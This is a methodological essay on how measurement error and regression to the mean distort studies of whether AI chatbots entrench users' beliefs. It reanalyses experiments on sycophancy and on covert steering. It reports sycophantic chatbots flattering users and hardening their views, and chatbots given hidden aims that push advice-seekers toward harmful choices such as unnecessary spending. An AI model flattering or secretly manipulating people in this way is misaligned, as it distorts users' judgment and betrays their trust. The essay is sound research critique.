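Excess movement measures whether beliefs move toward or away from 50%, whereas the Martingale Score measures how belief change varies with distance above or below the average starting belief. If everyone in a debunking study starts at 80% and falls to 70%, excess movement is positive, but the Martingale Score's slope cannot be estimated because all the starting beliefs are the same.

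Noise inflates excess movement by twice the error variance. In the running example with no influence, the average squared change is 0.02 on the 0–1 scale and uncertainty does not fall, so excess movement is 0.02. Participants would therefore seem to overreact to information, even though they received none.

Augenblick and Rabin derived this inflation but did not think it explained their own results. They found that predictions by more than 3,000 forecasters about nearly 300 geopolitical events moved 20% more than a Bayesian's should. In a simulation, noise could produce that much excess only if 95% of the reports from someone whose true belief was 50% covered a range of nearly 50 points. They considered that much error unreasonable. The corresponding range in the running example is already 39 points, so assuming that errors are smaller than this may be less safe for survey participants dragging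 a slider than for practised forecasters.

They also argue that large random swings may be real changes of belief, which a test of rationality should detect. The standard model of ratings treats the effect of a passing mood as measurement error, but someone whose beliefs change with their mood is not updating like a Bayesian.

Akke and colleagues use consecutive changes in measured belief to estimate how much measurement error inflates excess movement. An upward error in the second of three measurements makes the first change too large and the second too small. The product of the two changes therefore equals, on average, the negative of the error variance, and the inflation to subtract is twice that variance. For their simulated agent, this correction reduced excess movement from +0.0241 to −0.0013. The method assumes that real changes do not reverse themselves. If an agent overreacts and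 then returns to its earlier view, the correction removes some of the real overreaction along with the noise.

### Overreaction in models that received new data

After these corrections, Akke and colleagues found that five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, overreacted to evidence. The models chose batches of chemistry and biology experiments, saw the results, and chose again. A judge model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they gave each option of being in the best combination. The slope was negative and excess movement was positive at every step, whether the prompt contained full chemical names or only arbitrary labels. The first update was about three times as large as later ones.

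The researchers also inferred beliefs from which experiments the models chose. The inferred beliefs agreed fairly well with the judge's estimates (r = 0.76) and showed the same overreaction, so the result doesn't depend entirely on how emphatically the models wrote.

This doesn't refute the earlier finding of entrenchment. In He and colleagues' study, models mostly reasoned without receiving new information, whereas Akke and colleagues' models received experimental results in every round. The noise correction would also make the earlier positive scores larger, not negative, because independent error biases the slope downwards.

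### The same correction in a study of users

To use the correction with people, researchers need two ratings before the chat. Call them A and B, and call the post rating C. Then

corrected slope = covariance of (C − B) and A ÷ covariance of B and A

If the chat moves every belief in the running example 10% further from 50, this slope is 40 ÷ 400 = +0.10, the true value. The table compares it with the simpler slopes. The comparison assumes that participants gave rating A on an earlier day, with an error unrelated to those in the other ratings.

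| What happens between ratings B and C | Slope in AI arm | Slope in control arm | Difference | Corrected slope in AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chat has no effect | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| The chat moves beliefs 10% further from 50 | −0.12 | −0.20 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| The chat moves beliefs 10% closer to 50 | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| The chat raises every belief by 5 points | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
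| The chat only reminds people of rating B | −0.10 | −0.20 | +0.10 | 0 |
| The chat only makes people use the scale 10% more widely | −0.12 | −0.20 | +0.08 | +0.10 |

In the reminder example, using the earlier rating works, but using a control arm alone does not. The reverse happens if participants give A and B a few minutes apart. If the errors in those two ratings correlate at 0.5, and the error in C is independent, the corrected slope for the entrenching chat is (40 − 50) ÷ 450 = −0.02. The control arm's corrected slope is −0.11, so the difference between the arms is still about +0.09. Using both an earlier rating and a control arm protects a study against more kinds of error than using either alone.

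As with duplicate ratings, researchers should apply any entry threshold to the instrument, here rating A. They also need a fairly large sample, about 540 people to detect a corrected slope of +0.10 in one arm.

The slopes in the table can't be used to detect the chat that raises every belief by 5 points, because that change, though completely predictable, doesn't depend on the starting belief. In its model of non-Bayesian updating, *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) distinguishes drift towards a particular answer, whatever the prior, from what it calls confirmatory updating, where a person's belief in an answer rises if they already consider it likely. A persuasive chatbot could cause such drift without any entrenchment, so researchers should report the average change beside the slope.

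### When the scale stretches

The last row of the table is a harder problem, because a change in how participants use the scale can look like entrenchment. Suppose that after a long conversation, a believer's rating goes from 70 to 72 and a sceptic's from 30 to 28, though neither person's belief has changed. Every slope would then look the same as under real entrenchment. A control arm removes any added spread in the ratings that comes from answering the question twice, but not spread that the AI conversation causes. Researchers could ask participants to rate a few unrelated claims before and after the conversation. If those ratings also spread out, the participants are probably using the scale differently.

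Stretching might also explain some of the positive scores for language models. He and colleagues gave the judge all the steps of a piece of reasoning at once and asked it to fill in the probabilities in order, starting with its initial belief. If the judge gave cautious probabilities at first and more confident ones later, the slope would be positive. The instructions also asked for the judge's own estimate, as an independent observer, of how likely the answer was after each step. The scores may therefore partly measure how convincing the reasoning was to another model.

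The agreement between judges suggests that their errors were not independent from step to step. GPT-4o's scores had correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 with those of other judges, including two people. If a correlation of 0.75 reflected independent, equally large errors at every step, a perfectly rational model would score about −0.25, and the observed positive scores would imply extreme entrenchment. More likely, a judge who rates an argument too highly at one step also does so at the next. Such persistent errors bias the slope less, but errors could still grow over the steps.

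Even a little stretching adds up, since a slope of 0.037 per step around a midpoint of 50% would take a belief from 70% to 79% over ten steps. Having the judge score each step in a separate request, in random order, would make it harder for one answer to influence the next.

### When zero is the wrong benchmark

The Martingale Score also requires starting beliefs to be right on average, so that, for example, 80% of the claims a person rates at 80% are true. A rational person expects their average change in belief to be zero, but it is zero in the data only if their starting beliefs meet this requirement. Augenblick and Rabin note that someone who updates correctly from a mistaken prior will, on average, move towards the correct one.

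Suppose a cautious user gives 60% probability to each claim in a set where 80% are true, and 40% to each claim in a set where 20% are true. They consult a source that is right 80% of the time and apply Bayes' rule correctly. Their average belief rises from 60% to 67% for the first set and falls from 40% to 33% for the second. The slope of belief change on starting belief is strongly positive, even though the user has only corrected for being too cautious.

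Language models that hedge their first answers might show the same pattern. But correcting an overly cautious belief should make forecasts more accurate, and larger scores are linked to less accurate forecasts. This is evidence against hedging as the explanation, but it doesn't rule it out for moral and political questions, where no answer is available for comparison.

Studies of AI persuasion often violate the requirement by design. Most of the conspiracy theories in the debunking experiments were false, yet participants' average belief was above 80. A perfectly accurate and persuasive AI would bring everyone to 0 on a false theory. People who began at 100 would fall by 100 points and people who began at 60 would fall by 60, so the slope of change on starting belief would be −1 even though no one had overreacted.

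Asking many people about one claim can also produce a nonzero slope, even if they all reason well. Suppose equal numbers start at 20%, 50% and 80%, and all see the same evidence, which is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, they move to 50%, 80% and 94%. The slope of change on starting belief is about −0.26, because those who started at 80% had less room to move. To use zero as a benchmark, researchers need many claims with known answers and must check that participants' prior ratings match how often the claims are true. Comparing randomized arms still shows whether the AI changed the slope, but not whether the change was rational.

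Even when starting beliefs are accurate, the sign of the slope does not show which error someone is making. Augenblick and Rabin show that putting too much weight on one's prior and too little on new evidence both tend to move beliefs away from 50%. Suppose someone is rightly 80% sure and receives evidence that is right 75% of the time. If they give it half its proper weight (measured in log odds), they will move to 87% when it supports their belief and 70% when it opposes it, and their average belief will rise to 81%. If they give it double weight, they will move to 97% or 31%, and the average will fall to 74%. People who respond too weakly to good arguments may therefore produce a positive slope even if they have no tendency to build up their own side.

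The strength of the evidence could reverse the sign of the slope. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. Participants reacted too much to signals that were right less than about 64% of the time and too little to stronger ones. They treated the weakest signals as twice as strong as they were. If people respond to a chatbot's arguments in the same way, a chatbot with excellent evidence could produce a more positive slope than one with poor evidence. A researcher comparing the two might then wrongly conclude that the chatbot with better evidence entrenches its users' beliefs.

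## Counting the individuals whose beliefs hardened

Most readers will understand "one user in five became more convinced" more easily than a slope of 0.08. A head count can also show harm that an average obscures. The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of 100 people who believe the moon landing was fake. After a fact-check, 70 keep their view, 20 give it up and 10 become more convinced. The average improves, but anyone who publishes fact-checks would want to know about the 10. The post also raises the possibility that those 10 didn't really harden and their ratings were just inaccurate. The same doubt applies to any simple count of rising ratings, such as the 17% of DebunkBot users counted as more certain.

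### How many people appear to harden by chance

In the running example, the difference between two ratings has an SD of 14.1 points when no belief changes. About 24% of people therefore have ratings that rise by at least 10 points, and another 24% have ratings that fall by at least 10. The mean absolute change is 0.798 × 14.1 ≈ 11.3 points. The table shows how these figures depend on the size of the error.

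| Error SD of each rating | Mean absolute change | Rise by 10 points or more | Rise by 20 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.6 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 11.3 | 24% | 8% |
| 15 | 16.9 | 32% | 17% |

Upward and downward errors inflate an average absolute change, because taking absolute values stops them from cancelling as they would in an average change. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the inflation.

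A rise in belief also counts as entrenchment only if the person already leaned towards believing the claim. In the running example, two-thirds of the people who rise by 10 points or more started below 50, so they moved away from their original lean. Regression to the mean makes such rises more common among sceptics. Among people who first answer 20, 38% rise by at least 10 points, compared with 12% of those who first answer 80. If a researcher instead measures movement relative to each person's original lean, 16% of people appear to harden by 10 points or more and 32% appear to soften by as much.

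### Beliefs that rose without a correction

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, measured how often this happens in practice. They studied the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to weaken. In two experiments, American participants rated 21 false and 21 true claims from 0 to 10. One of the false claims was that Marmite, the British yeast spread, is made mainly from meat. After each rating, the correction group learned whether the claim was true and read a short explanation. The control group only gave ratings. Three weeks later, 388 people in the first experiment and 532 in the second rated the claims again.

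On average, corrections lowered belief in both experiments. Swire-Thompson and colleagues then calculated a backfire rate for each claim, the percentage of people whose rating rose by two or more points. They ignored one-point rises because someone hesitating between 7 and 8 might choose either.

In the first experiment, the average backfire rate after a correction was 12.65%, but 24.03% of ratings in the control group rose by as much without any correction. The first figure alone therefore doesn't show that fact-checks backfire on one person in eight. Error with an SD of about 1.5 points on the 0–10 scale could produce the control group's rate. Part of the rise was probably real, since average belief in the control group went up slightly. The researchers attribute this to the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe statements more when they are repeated.

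The first experiment collected its two groups at different times and did not assign people at random. The second used random assignment, but the article describes the control group's backfire rate as significantly higher while giving 14.05% for the control group and 24.82% for the correction group. The two numbers are probably swapped, because the test statistic has the same sign as in the first experiment, and the control rate was higher for every individual claim where the rates differed significantly.

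Claims with less reliable ratings had higher backfire rates. The correlation between reliability and backfire rate was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second, so reliability accounted for 37% and 53% of the variance in backfire rates between claims. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 21 claims, and the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from roughly −0.24 to −0.82. A claim's perceived importance did not predict its backfire rate. Less familiar claims backfired more in the second experiment, but their ratings were also less reliable, and familiarity explained only an additional 6.6% of the variance after reliability was accounted for.

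Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that low reliability can mean people have no settled view. Such people might also be easier to push in either direction, so the correlation between low reliability and rising ratings doesn't prove that measurement error caused the rises. The control group is stronger evidence, because it received no correction and its ratings still rose more often than the corrected group's.

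Reliability is also only a rough guide to how many false backfires to expect, because their number depends on the size of the error in scale points. If underlying beliefs in the running example had an SD of 10 instead of 20, reliability would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, but the scores of 24% of people would still rise by 10 points or more. Researchers should report the error SD as well.

The two-point rule has a drawback for studies of firm believers, because someone who starts at 9 or 10 can't rise by two points and so can never be counted as hardening. Swire-Thompson and colleagues do argue that the rule reduces ceiling effects, because a rise from 8 to 10 counts as much as a rise from 3 to 10.

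Asking several questions about each belief reduces the number of false backfires. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) used several questions per belief for this reason, and failed to replicate a reported backfire effect. In an earlier review of 72 measures from 31 studies, by three of the same researchers, half of the measures used a single question, but those accounted for 81% of the reported backfire effects. In the running example, averaging four questions with independent errors would cut the share of people whose scores rise by 10 points or more from 24% to 8%.

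### A 15.8-point change in advice conversations

Some AI studies report the average absolute change instead of a count. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that secretly steer people who ask for everyday advice. Their 1,035 participants chose a question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with GPT-4o. In four of the six randomly assigned conditions, the chatbot had a hidden aim that was either harmful, such as encouraging unnecessary spending, or prosocial, such as pointing out cheaper options. In the other two, it was told to give balanced advice.

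The average absolute change in participants' ratings was 15.8 points. Random error with an SD of 14 points in each rating would produce the same average even if nobody's belief had changed. This average also includes the neutral conditions, so it can't be the effect of hidden aims.

The control conditions give a better estimate. According to the first version of the paper, ratings moved an average of 5.83 points towards the hidden aim, compared with a rise of 1.44 points after a neutral chat, a difference of about 4.4 points or 0.20 standard deviations. The standard deviation of individual changes was almost the same in both groups, 22.11 with a hidden aim and 22.05 without, so most of the movement in people's ratings had little to do with hidden aims.

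Absolute change is a poor measure of an effect this small. If individual changes with these means and SDs were normally distributed, the mean absolute change would be 18.3 points with a hidden aim and 17.6 without, so a difference of 4.4 points between the arms would shrink to 0.7. The real means must be somewhat lower, since the overall average was 15.8. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses belief shift to test whether an interface that exposes manipulation can reduce its influence. If a study of this kind measured absolute change, an interface that removed the whole effect would barely change the result.

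The neutral conditions don't show how much of the movement was error, because hearing balanced arguments can change people's minds in both directions. Measuring that error would require another control group that rates the same statement twice without discussing it. That group would also help explain why ratings rose by 3.45 points after neutral chats that were not personalized (p = 0.03). Shen and colleagues suggest that the AI may have caused a modest drift, but ratings in Swire-Thompson's control groups rose without any AI.

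The researchers repeated the study with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 participants. The mean absolute change was 15.8 points, versus 15.7 for GPT-4o in the same comparison. They take the match as evidence that their findings generalize across models. But if error produced most of the movement, any two chatbots would give similar figures on the same scale. The relevant comparison is between the hidden-aim and neutral conditions within the Gemini study.

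#### Predicting who changed

Error also affects the study's findings about prediction. Shen and colleagues report that existing tools for detecting manipulation correlate poorly with absolute belief change, with one persuasiveness score correlating at only 0.137. Even a perfect tool would correlate poorly with this measure. Suppose a chat in the running example changes beliefs by random amounts with a mean of zero and an SD of 10 points. A tool that predicted the exact size of every true change would still correlate at only 0.30 with the absolute change in ratings.

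In the study, four language models also predicted each person's post rating from the conversation and the prior rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, which the researchers present as evidence that the conversations contain information about belief change. But in the running example, applying the formula for regression to the mean, without reading the conversations, would give a correlation of 0.32, and noisier ratings would raise it. To find out what the conversations add, researchers should compare the models with a prediction based on the prior rating alone.

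### Comparing counts between arms

A randomized control arm shows how many people would have appeared to harden anyway. Shen and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that harmful aims doubled the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). Doubling the odds less than doubles the share of people who shift. If half of the comparison group shifted that way, two-thirds of the other group would.

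The difference between the arms is usually smaller than the true share of people who hardened. Suppose an AI argues against a claim in the running example, which raises belief in the claim by 15 points for a fifth of its users and doesn't change the rest. Ratings rise by 10 points or more for 32% of people in the AI arm and 24% in the control arm, a difference of only 8 percentage points. Some of the people who hardened would have given a higher second rating anyway, and downward errors hide the change in others. As long as the AI doesn't make ratings noisier, the difference is a minimum, so at least 8% of people hardened.

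When the rates are equal, this minimum is zero, and the number of people who hardened remains unknown. In the third row of the table, for example, a fifth of users harden, but the rate is the same as in the control arm.

| What happens to underlying beliefs | Rise by 10 or more | Fall by 10 or more | Average change | SD of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes (control arm) | 24% | 24% | 0 | 14.1 |
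| A fifth rise by 15 points | 32% | 20% | +3 | 15.4 |
| A fifth rise by 15 points and two-fifths fall by 15 | 24% | 36% | −3 | 18.1 |
| Everyone falls by 3 points, and the second rating has an error SD of 15 | 24% | 35% | −3 | 18.0 |

If more people softened, the rate in the AI arm would drop below the control rate even though a fifth of users had still hardened. The lower backfire rate in Swire-Thompson's correction group therefore doesn't prove that corrections never backfire. Without further assumptions, the two rates are consistent with corrections having caused none or all of the 12.65% of rises. It is far-fetched that they caused all of them, because they would also have had to prevent every rise that would otherwise have happened. The experiments do support the conclusion that corrections lower belief on balance, which matters more to a fact-checker deciding whether to publish.

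Comparing the whole distribution of changes can show what a single count misses. In the third row of the table, the number of large falls and the wider spread of changes both show that the chat had an effect. But the fourth row looks almost the same, even though every belief fell slightly and nobody hardened. Its spread is wider because the chat made the second rating less consistent. Researchers can test for this by asking for the post rating twice, ideally with other questions in between. If the chat made ratings noisier, the two answers will disagree more in the AI arm than in the control arm.

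The SDs in Shen and colleagues' two groups are nearly identical, so there is no sign that hidden aims affected some people much more than others. But allowing for sampling error, and assuming that the effects were unrelated to people's other changes, the size of the effect could still have varied between people with an SD of almost 10 points.

### Deciding whether one person changed

Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether a particular patient has improved. They often use a reliable-change threshold, which is the smallest change that error alone would rarely produce:

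threshold = 1.96 × √2 × error SD

In the running example, the threshold is 27.7 points. If nobody's belief actually changes, measured belief will rise by more than that for only 2.5% of people and fall by more than that for another 2.5%. A threshold based on the changes in Shen and colleagues' neutral conditions is about 43 points.

A strict threshold misses most people who really change. If 200 of 1,000 users harden by 15 points and the other 800 stay the same, the threshold identifies only 37 of the 200. It also labels 20 of the 800 as hardened because their ratings rose by chance. About a third of the people it labels as hardened are false positives, even though it mislabels only 2.5% of the people who didn't change.

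The basic threshold also ignores regression to the mean. People who first answer 20 exceed it by chance about 5% of the time, compared with 0.6% of those who first answer 80. A better method uses the control arm to predict each person's post rating from their prior rating, then counts them as hardened if their actual post rating is far enough above the prediction, which in the running example means 26.3 points. Someone who first answered 80 has a predicted post rating of 74, so they would need to answer 100.3, which is above the scale's maximum. With ratings this noisy, a study of people who start at 80 or above could not identify anyone whose belief hardened.

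Collecting more ratings per person lowers the threshold. With four ratings before the chat and four after, all with independent errors, it falls from 27.7 to 13.9 points. Reducing it to 10 points takes eight ratings before and eight after. Because people remember their answers, researchers would have to use different questions about the same belief or spread the ratings over several days to keep the errors independent.

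Even a reliable change doesn't show that the AI caused it. Researchers can learn more by randomizing within each person. For example, a person could rate 40 claims, discuss a random 20 of them with an AI, and then rate all 40 again. If the AI has the same effect on every claim discussed and no effect on the others, the difference in average change between the two sets has a standard error of about 4.5 points. An effect of 9 points or more would then be distinguishable from error in that one person. This comparison would show how the person tends to respond to the AI, but not which of the 20 beliefs had hardened.

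## What the sycophancy experiments show once these checks are applied

Experiments with sycophantic chatbots have produced results that seem to conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that people who discussed a personal conflict with such a chatbot were more convinced they were in the right. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports more extreme political attitudes. Batista and Griffiths found that an ordinary chatbot left people more confident but rarely correct. Yet Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot made people's choices more similar, and Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found no association between sycophancy and opinion change in spoken conversations.

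Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured and what they compared the chatbot with.

| Experiments | Participants | Measured before the chat | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 | None reported | A disapproving reply |
| Rathje and colleagues | 3,285 | Attitude and certainty | Disagreeable and standard chatbots |
| Batista and Griffiths | 557 | Confidence in a first guess | Chatbots giving other kinds of examples |
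| Frantzi and colleagues | 616 | Opinion from 0 to 10 | Recording one's own views |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 | Direction of leaning | No chat |

### An agreeable reply compared with a disapproving one

In two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 1,605 Americans imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the person's actions or agreed with the forum. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. In a third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

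The researchers regressed each rating on the assigned type of reply. People who got an agreeable reply rated themselves more in the right than those who did not, by 2.07 and 1.55 points in the imagined conflicts and by 1.03 points in their own (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points respectively.

The article reports these ratings only from after the AI's reply. Regression to the mean can't have produced the differences between groups, because the researchers assigned the replies at random. But without an earlier rating or an untreated group, the experiments can't show that anyone's view hardened. In the third experiment, participants' average rating of how much they were in the right was roughly 5.2 after the agreeable chatbot and 4.2 after the disapproving one. If they would have averaged 4.2 without any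 AI, the agreeable chatbot caused the whole difference, but if they would have averaged 5.2, the disapproving chatbot caused it by lowering their ratings.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, explaining that participants often took neutral replies as approval. A chat about an unrelated topic would avoid this problem. The missing baseline matters because their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. The experiment therefore shows the effect of replacing a typical chatbot with a disapproving one, rather than the effect of asking a typical chatbot instead of thinking the conflict over alone.

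The choice of conflicts also limits the result. In the imagined conflicts, participants had no long-held view for the reply to entrench. For the real ones, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) deliberately asked about ambiguous situations so that beliefs could change, as they explain in an earlier version of the article, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. People who are sure they were right may react differently.

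Within those limits, the difference between the arms is convincing, and it appears in what participants wrote as well as in their ratings. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologized or admitted fault after the disapproving reply, compared with 50% after the agreeable one.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested whether warnings help people who seek advice about such conflicts. One label disclosed that the adviser was an AI, another that it was sycophantic, and a third that it was sycophantic and what impact this can have. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot, but none meaningfully lowered people's belief that they were in the right or made them more willing to repair the relationship. Comparing labelled and unlabelled chats measures only the effect of the label, and the two groups' ratings would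 also have matched if the chatbot had influenced no one. The evidence that sycophantic chatbots influence people comes from earlier experiments such as Cheng and colleagues'.

### Recording which way people lean

Rathje and colleagues studied four language models. They began with GPT-4o and gun control, then added three more political topics, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. Participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot, as Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes. Agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots did the reverse.

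Regression to the mean doesn't affect these findings as long as the comparison is between the randomly assigned chatbots. Folded and signed extremity should also give similar results here, because few people are likely to reverse their position on gun control in one brief conversation.

In their discussion of these experiments, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, while explicitly agreeable or disagreeable ones sometimes did. The experiments therefore support the claim that a chatbot instructed to agree can push people further in the direction they already lean politically, but not the same claim about the chatbots people normally use.

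Conlon and Schwardmann had each participant make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. After the participant stated a leaning, the researchers randomly assigned that decision to no chat, an ordinary chatbot, or a chatbot told to help the person feel confident in their leaning. To estimate how the chat changed the gap between people with opposite leanings, they regressed the choice on the leaning and allowed the chat's effect to differ by the direction of the leaning.

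The extra instruction raised the share of arguments that supported the user's leaning from 62% to 77%. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, and the more sycophantic one narrowed it by 0.03 (95% confidence interval from a narrowing of 0.10 to a widening of 0.04). Added sycophancy therefore moved people about 0.18 standard deviations further toward their leaning than the ordinary chatbot did, but left them no more polarized than people who had decided alone.

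This result is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding. Suppose people's average rating of how right they were is 5.5 out of 7 with no chat, 5.2 after talking to a typical chatbot, and 4.2 after talking to a disapproving one. Comparing the two chatbots would show that the typical one raises the rating by a point, while comparing the typical chatbot with no chat would show that it lowers the rating by 0.3.

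Because each participant experienced all three conditions, an ordinary chatbot might have seemed critical to someone who had just used a flattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann checked for this by comparing the first five decisions with the last five. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.18 standard deviations in the first five and 0.24 in the last five, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.36).

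The conflict with Rathje and colleagues' findings is harder to resolve. Chatbots told to agree with users increased extremity in their experiments but did not widen the gap in Conlon and Schwardmann's. Political identity may explain this. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, but deciding how much to send a stranger is quite unlike defending a position on gun control. Opposing arguments may also explain it, since nearly a quarter of the arguments from Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot still went against the user's leaning. We don't yet know whether a chatbot that offered no opposing arguments would polarize such decisions.

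### Confidence in a guess that can change

Batista and Griffiths explain how sycophancy could mislead even a perfectly rational user. The user states a hypothesis, the chatbot produces an example that fits it, and the user mistakes the example for independent evidence. Suppose a user thinks a hidden rule is equally likely to be "consecutive even numbers" or "any even numbers". The narrow rule always produces a sequence like 8-10-12, while the broad one does so, say, 20% of the time. If the user names the narrow rule and the chatbot responds with 8-10-12, the user's confidence in it rises from 50% to 83%, and a second such example raises it to 96%. If the broad rule is true, a chatbot that ignored the guess would have produced a counterexample four times out of five.

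They also prove that a population of such users gets no closer to the truth. In the example, the half who name the narrow rule become 83% sure of it. Among the half who name the broad rule, average belief in the narrow one falls to 17%, so the overall average stays at 50%. The proof assumes that people name each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it, so they name a rule they think is 60% likely 60% of the time. If everyone instead named the rule they thought more likely, average belief in a narrow rule would rise from 60% to 88%, whether or not the rule was true.

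In their 2-4-6 experiment, Batista and Griffiths compared the change in confidence from the first of the three rounds to the last:

| Examples the chatbot gave | Average change in confidence | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the participant's rule | +9.5 | 8.4% |
| Whatever unmodified GPT-5.1 produced | +5.4 | 5.9% |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's rule | −20.6 | 14.1% |
| Random even numbers | −56.8 | 29.5% |

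Participants could change their rule before each rating, so these figures sometimes compare confidence in two different rules. Someone who was 80% sure of "increases by 2", saw it fail, and then gave "even numbers" a 30% chance would show a 50-point fall despite having moved to the right answer. The −56.8 therefore combines lost confidence in old rules with caution about new ones. The +9.5 probably comes closer to measuring entrenchment, since people who saw only examples that fitted their rule had little reason to change it. Asking everyone to rate their first rule again at the end would have measured entrenchment directly.

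The +5.4 for unmodified GPT-5.1 has a different weakness, which is that it lacks a suitable baseline. Batista and Griffiths tested whether it was above zero using only the 105 people in that arm (one-sided p = 0.009). Regression to the mean shouldn't shift their average, because nobody selected them by their first rating. But restating a rule three times might make people surer of it, and the study had no group that restated a rule without seeing new examples. The groups that saw contradictory or random sequences can't serve as this baseline, because their examples were evidence against most people's guesses.

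A few missing ratings could also undo this result. If the arm began with 111 people, a fifth of the sample, six gave no final rating. If each of those six had lost 50 points of confidence, the average gain would have been 2.4 points and no longer significant.

Batista and Griffiths also describe unmodified GPT-5.1 as statistically equivalent to the chatbot that chose fitting examples. They counted any difference within 11.3 points as equivalent, a margin about twice as large as the +5.4. The data are compatible with the two chatbots having similar effects, but also with one raising confidence considerably more than the other.

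Missing ratings cannot explain the contrast with random examples, even though the share missing ranged from 1.8% among people who saw fitting examples to 16.1% among those who saw random ones. If everyone with a missing rating in the random arm had kept their original confidence, the arm's average would still have fallen by about 48 points. For the average change to reach +5.4, each of them would have had to gain about 330 points on a 100-point scale.

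The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that people who used unmodified GPT-5.1 ended up much more confident in their current rule, and less often right, than people who saw random examples. It does not establish whether the chatbot made them more confident than they would have become without it.

Conlon and Schwardmann's no-chat group provides that comparison for another kind of task. Compared with that group, the ordinary chatbot did raise certainty. The more sycophantic version raised it further but reduced errors by less, although the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis. Some of the extra certainty was therefore probably unjustified.

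In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with a chatbot given an "objective" persona, compared with 3.6% for the baseline chatbot. The overall test of confidence decreases was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that a less sycophantic chatbot turned more wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones than a more sycophantic chatbot did (p = 0.005). The p-value may be too small, because the test treated 576 beliefs as independent even though each person rated at least a dozen statements.

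### When the AI takes a side at random

Frantzi and colleagues asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"), before and after a spoken conversation of about ten minutes with GPT-4o. In two arms they told the model to hold one of these positions, and in a third they gave it no position. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views. The researchers regressed the second rating on the arm, the first rating and their interaction, with robust standard errors, following Winston Lin's method.

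Compared with the control group, ratings moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the AI was assigned that position and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned the opposite position. They also moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" when the AI had no assigned position (p = 0.011). But if everyone shifts in one direction, only the people who already leaned that way become more entrenched.

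The interaction between study arm and prior rating is a better test of entrenchment. Entrenchment would make the slope on the prior rating steeper in the AI arms than in the control arm, but it was flatter. The slope was 1.02 in the control arm. It was lower by 0.12 when the AI had no assigned position (p = 0.016), by 0.25 when the AI argued "not far enough" (p < 0.001), and by 0.06 when it argued "too far" (p = 0.135).

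The researchers assigned the AI's position at random, so whether it agreed with each user was also random. The regression can therefore estimate the effect of agreement, assuming that it centres prior ratings on the scale's midpoint, as the published graph does. The table gives the estimated shift, relative to the control group, for people who started 3 points from the midpoint.

| Position of the AI | People who leaned "not far enough" | People who leaned "too far" |
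|---|---|---|
| "Not far enough" | 0.21 further out | 1.71 back towards the other side |
| "Too far" | 0.56 back towards the other side | 0.20 further out |
| None assigned | 0.01 further out | 0.73 back towards the other side |

An AI that shared someone's position moved them about 0.2 points further from the midpoint, while one that opposed it moved them back by 0.6 to 1.7 points. The scale may account for part of this difference, because someone 3 points from the midpoint can move only 2 points further out.

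The control activity also casts doubt on the slopes, because people who made a short recording probably gave their second rating sooner than those who talked for ten minutes, and so may have remembered their first answer better. In the running example, a difference in memory between the arms changed the slope by 0.10, nearly as much as the difference of 0.12 for the AI without an assigned position.

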